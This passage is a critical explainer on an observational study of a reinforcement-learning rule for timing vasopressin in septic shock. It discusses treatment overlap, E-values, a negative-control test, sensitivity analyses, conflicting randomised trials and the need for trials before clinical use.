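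Overlap was still limited. The rule recommended vasopressin for 2,362 patients who eventually received it, but only 338 of them started it in the recommended hour. The rule never recommended it for another 1,333 of the outside patients. So treatment matched the rule throughout for at most about 1,700 of the 10,217 patients, or one in six. That is a far larger share than 25 in 3,855, but the main article does not give an effective sample size.

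The researchers calculated an E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to explain away a result. It was 1.46, meaning that a hidden factor could account for the whole association if it made both death and agreement (or disagreement) with the rule about 1.46 times as likely. A factor with a strength of only 1.27 would be enough to bring the edge of the interval to "no effect". By comparison, in the example of the useless drug, patients who looked worse were four times as likely to die. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that their data lack some important information, including the source of the infection and how soon doctors brought it under control.

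They also tested for an association between agreement with the rule and whether a death fell in an odd or even hour, where there should be none. The odds ratio was 1.17 (interval 0.94 to 1.44), which is not statistically significant, but the interval is too wide to rule out an error as large as the main result.

The association with mortality also depended on choices in the analysis. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and its interval included 1. The association was not significant with two-hour steps or when each part of the reward had equal weight.

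Earlier randomised trials are another reason for caution, because they found no significant reduction in deaths with vasopressin and little improvement in kidney problems, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study. Kalimouttou and colleagues, however, found that patients whose treatment agreed with the rule had about half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy. Better timing could explain the difference, since the earlier trials did not test this rule, but so could unmeasured differences between patients. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care specialist Natalie Achamallah says the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

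Kalimouttou and colleagues agree that bedside use would first require randomised trials. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the team plans to introduce the model in clinical settings before expanding nationally, but does not report that a trial has begun.
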